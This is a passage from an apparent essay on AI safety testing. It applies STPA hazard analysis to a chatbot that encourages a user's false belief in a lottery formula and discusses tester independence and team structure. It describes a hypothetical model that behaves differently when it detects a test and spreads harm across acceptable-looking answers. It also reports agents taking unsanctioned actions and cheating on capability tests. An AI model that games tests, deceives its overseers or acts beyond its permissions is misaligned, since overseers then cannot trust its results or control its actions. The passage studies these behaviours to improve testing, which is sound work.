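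The analysts can turn each scenario into a requirement. The chatbot's memory should record that the user *believes* he has a formula. Testers should keep insisting after it first disagrees. The developer should give relatives a way to report a problem and ask some users a month later what they did with the advice.

A threat model for the same chatbot might include a fraudster who uses it to sell lottery systems. It would probably leave out the memory, the encouraging instruction and the missing link to the man's wife, because no attacker needs them. An imaginative threat modeller could still think of all three, but STPA depends less on somebody having the right idea because it makes the analysts go through every action and every source of information. STPA doesn't show how often any of this happens, so the team still has to measure that.

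### When the chatbot has a strategy

Hazard analysis is weaker against a model that deceives its developers. STPA usually attributes an unsafe action to missing information or a mistaken understanding of the situation, such as training staff assuming that high ratings mean good advice. A strategic model may understand the situation accurately and still act unsafely because its aim differs from its developers' aim.

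Suppose the chatbot has learned to keep people talking for as long as possible, and challenges false beliefs only when it recognises a test. The control structure looks the same, but the test results that reach the managers are now misleading. The analysts can list "the model behaves differently in tests" as a scenario, but they need the methods of auditors and red teams to find out whether it is true. A strategic model could also spread the harm over many answers that each look acceptable, and an analyst who examines one action at a time might miss it.

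The method still has some use here. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a published scenario about AI that might work against its developer, and identified causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. Mylius recommends using it to supplement existing tests and check what they cover. A red team can use a hazard analysis to find where a deceptive model could do the most damage, and then play the part of that model.

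### Does it work on AI?

Researchers have so far shown that people can carry out such analyses on AI systems, but not that the analyses prevent harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA to AI and produced a guideline called PHASE. The adaptation had to deal with models that nobody can fully inspect, with uncertain abilities and complex outputs. It revealed possible sources of harm in how people develop and use an AI system.

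*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes an AI tool that helps carry out STPA, and the results of using STPA on the tool itself. The analysis found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. These are ordinary accidents that a search for attackers could easily miss. Another hazard, a tampered description that steers the analysis, could be an attack, so the method doesn't exclude attackers.

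*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that STPA becomes very complicated for systems that combine software, people and AI, and that its results depend on the analysts' opinions. If nobody lists "acting on a false belief" as a hazard, the later steps won't add it. Several of these projects use language models for part of the work, and a sycophantic model may just agree with the analysts' assumptions.

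Developers have had access to such methods for some time. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 hazard analysis of code-writing models, and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI co-wrote both papers. Yet in September 2025 Mylius found that none of the leading companies described a structured way of identifying hazards in any detail. OpenAI says in its later Frontier Governance Framework that it uses "structured processes" to identify risks, drawing on its own research and outside experts, but it describes them only briefly.

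### Skills beyond security

The lottery case calls for several kinds of knowledge. A statistician would see at once that the formula must be tested on draws the man hadn't used, and could work out how many conversations the team needs to test. A psychologist would know more about how people defend a belief and which kinds of correction they accept. A debt adviser would know when a foolish bet becomes a disaster. A security tester might be the one to keep pressing the chatbot until it gives in.

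The need for statistics is the best supported, because many mistakes in published tests came from unsuitable comparisons and unreliable judges. The UK institute employs people to work on such problems. One of its tools keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. The case for psychology is also good, because experiments on people showed that users mistake flattery for objectivity, which nobody could have learned from the model's answers alone.

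Ahmad and colleagues likewise report that scientists helped test OpenAI's o1 models on plans for biological experiments, and they recommend choosing testers to suit each model. But they don't compare mixed teams with teams of security specialists, so the case for any particular mixture rests mostly on common sense. Few developers could hire an expert for every subject people discuss with a chatbot, so a small permanent team could bring in experts when usage data show that many people are asking about a subject such as debt or medicine.

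### How independent should testers be?

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive as its head of safety left, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, and Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. By August it had a new head of safety. A shared boss can help, because testers who find a fault need the training staff to fix it, and auditors do better when they can see the training data. But the same executive may have to choose between meeting a research deadline and addressing a tester's doubts.

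Anthropic has unusually specific rules for the outsiders who review its risk reports. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. Individual reviewers may not be related to or live with anyone at Anthropic. The Trust must approve the reviewers. However, Anthropic guarantees a full outside review only when the public version of a report omits important information and the report covers a model that either could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers or dramatically speeds up AI progress. The Trust can request a review at other times.

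Rules about money would not have been enough to catch the problem with the GPT-4o update. An outside firm that repeated OpenAI's A/B test with different users would probably also have found that people liked the new version. Testers need evidence that didn't influence the training, such as experts' opinions of the answers or what users did afterwards. They also need to control their own test examples, so that the training staff can't use them all.

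Inside a company, a sensible minimum would be that testers' pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, and that testers can take a disagreement to someone other than the head of training. Anthropic already has a similar rule that lets staff who think the company has broken its scaling policy report this to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### One team or several?

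Recent incidents favour a combined team. During a routine test of hacking ability, the UK institute discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its Red Team also found cheating in all of the institute's tests of cyber capability. In both cases, a test of what models *can* do revealed something about what they *tend* to do. If separate teams study capabilities and tendencies, the team running the test may treat cheating as a scoring problem and never tell the team that studies it. Constantin makes a related complaint that OpenAI's division by subject means no single team now has the whole picture.

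But a combined team has to set priorities, and it would often postpone work on a slightly too agreeable model to handle emergencies, such as a model attacking another company. Security specialists may also judge success by the number of attacks that work, which is a poor measure of progress on a tendency such as flattery. The UK institute's sycophancy study may have benefited from being done by a group that studies how AI influences people.

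Failures without an attacker should probably go to a small separate team that shares its tools and incident reports with the security and misuse teams. It would do the hazard analyses, measure how often the failures occur, and stay responsible for each one until someone fixes it. It should also be able to hold an update for a fixed period while it measures a suspected change. A joint group with the red team would investigate failures that might involve a deceptive model, because neither team could do this well alone.

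This recommendation rests on argument because neither the companies nor the institute reports how combined and separate teams compare. An auditing game could provide some evidence. A referee could prepare several models, some with a tendency to flatter users, some with a hidden goal and some with neither, and give them to both kinds of team with the same budget. To test the teams on more than the model, the referee should also hide a fault in the software around it, such as a memory that records users' beliefs as facts.
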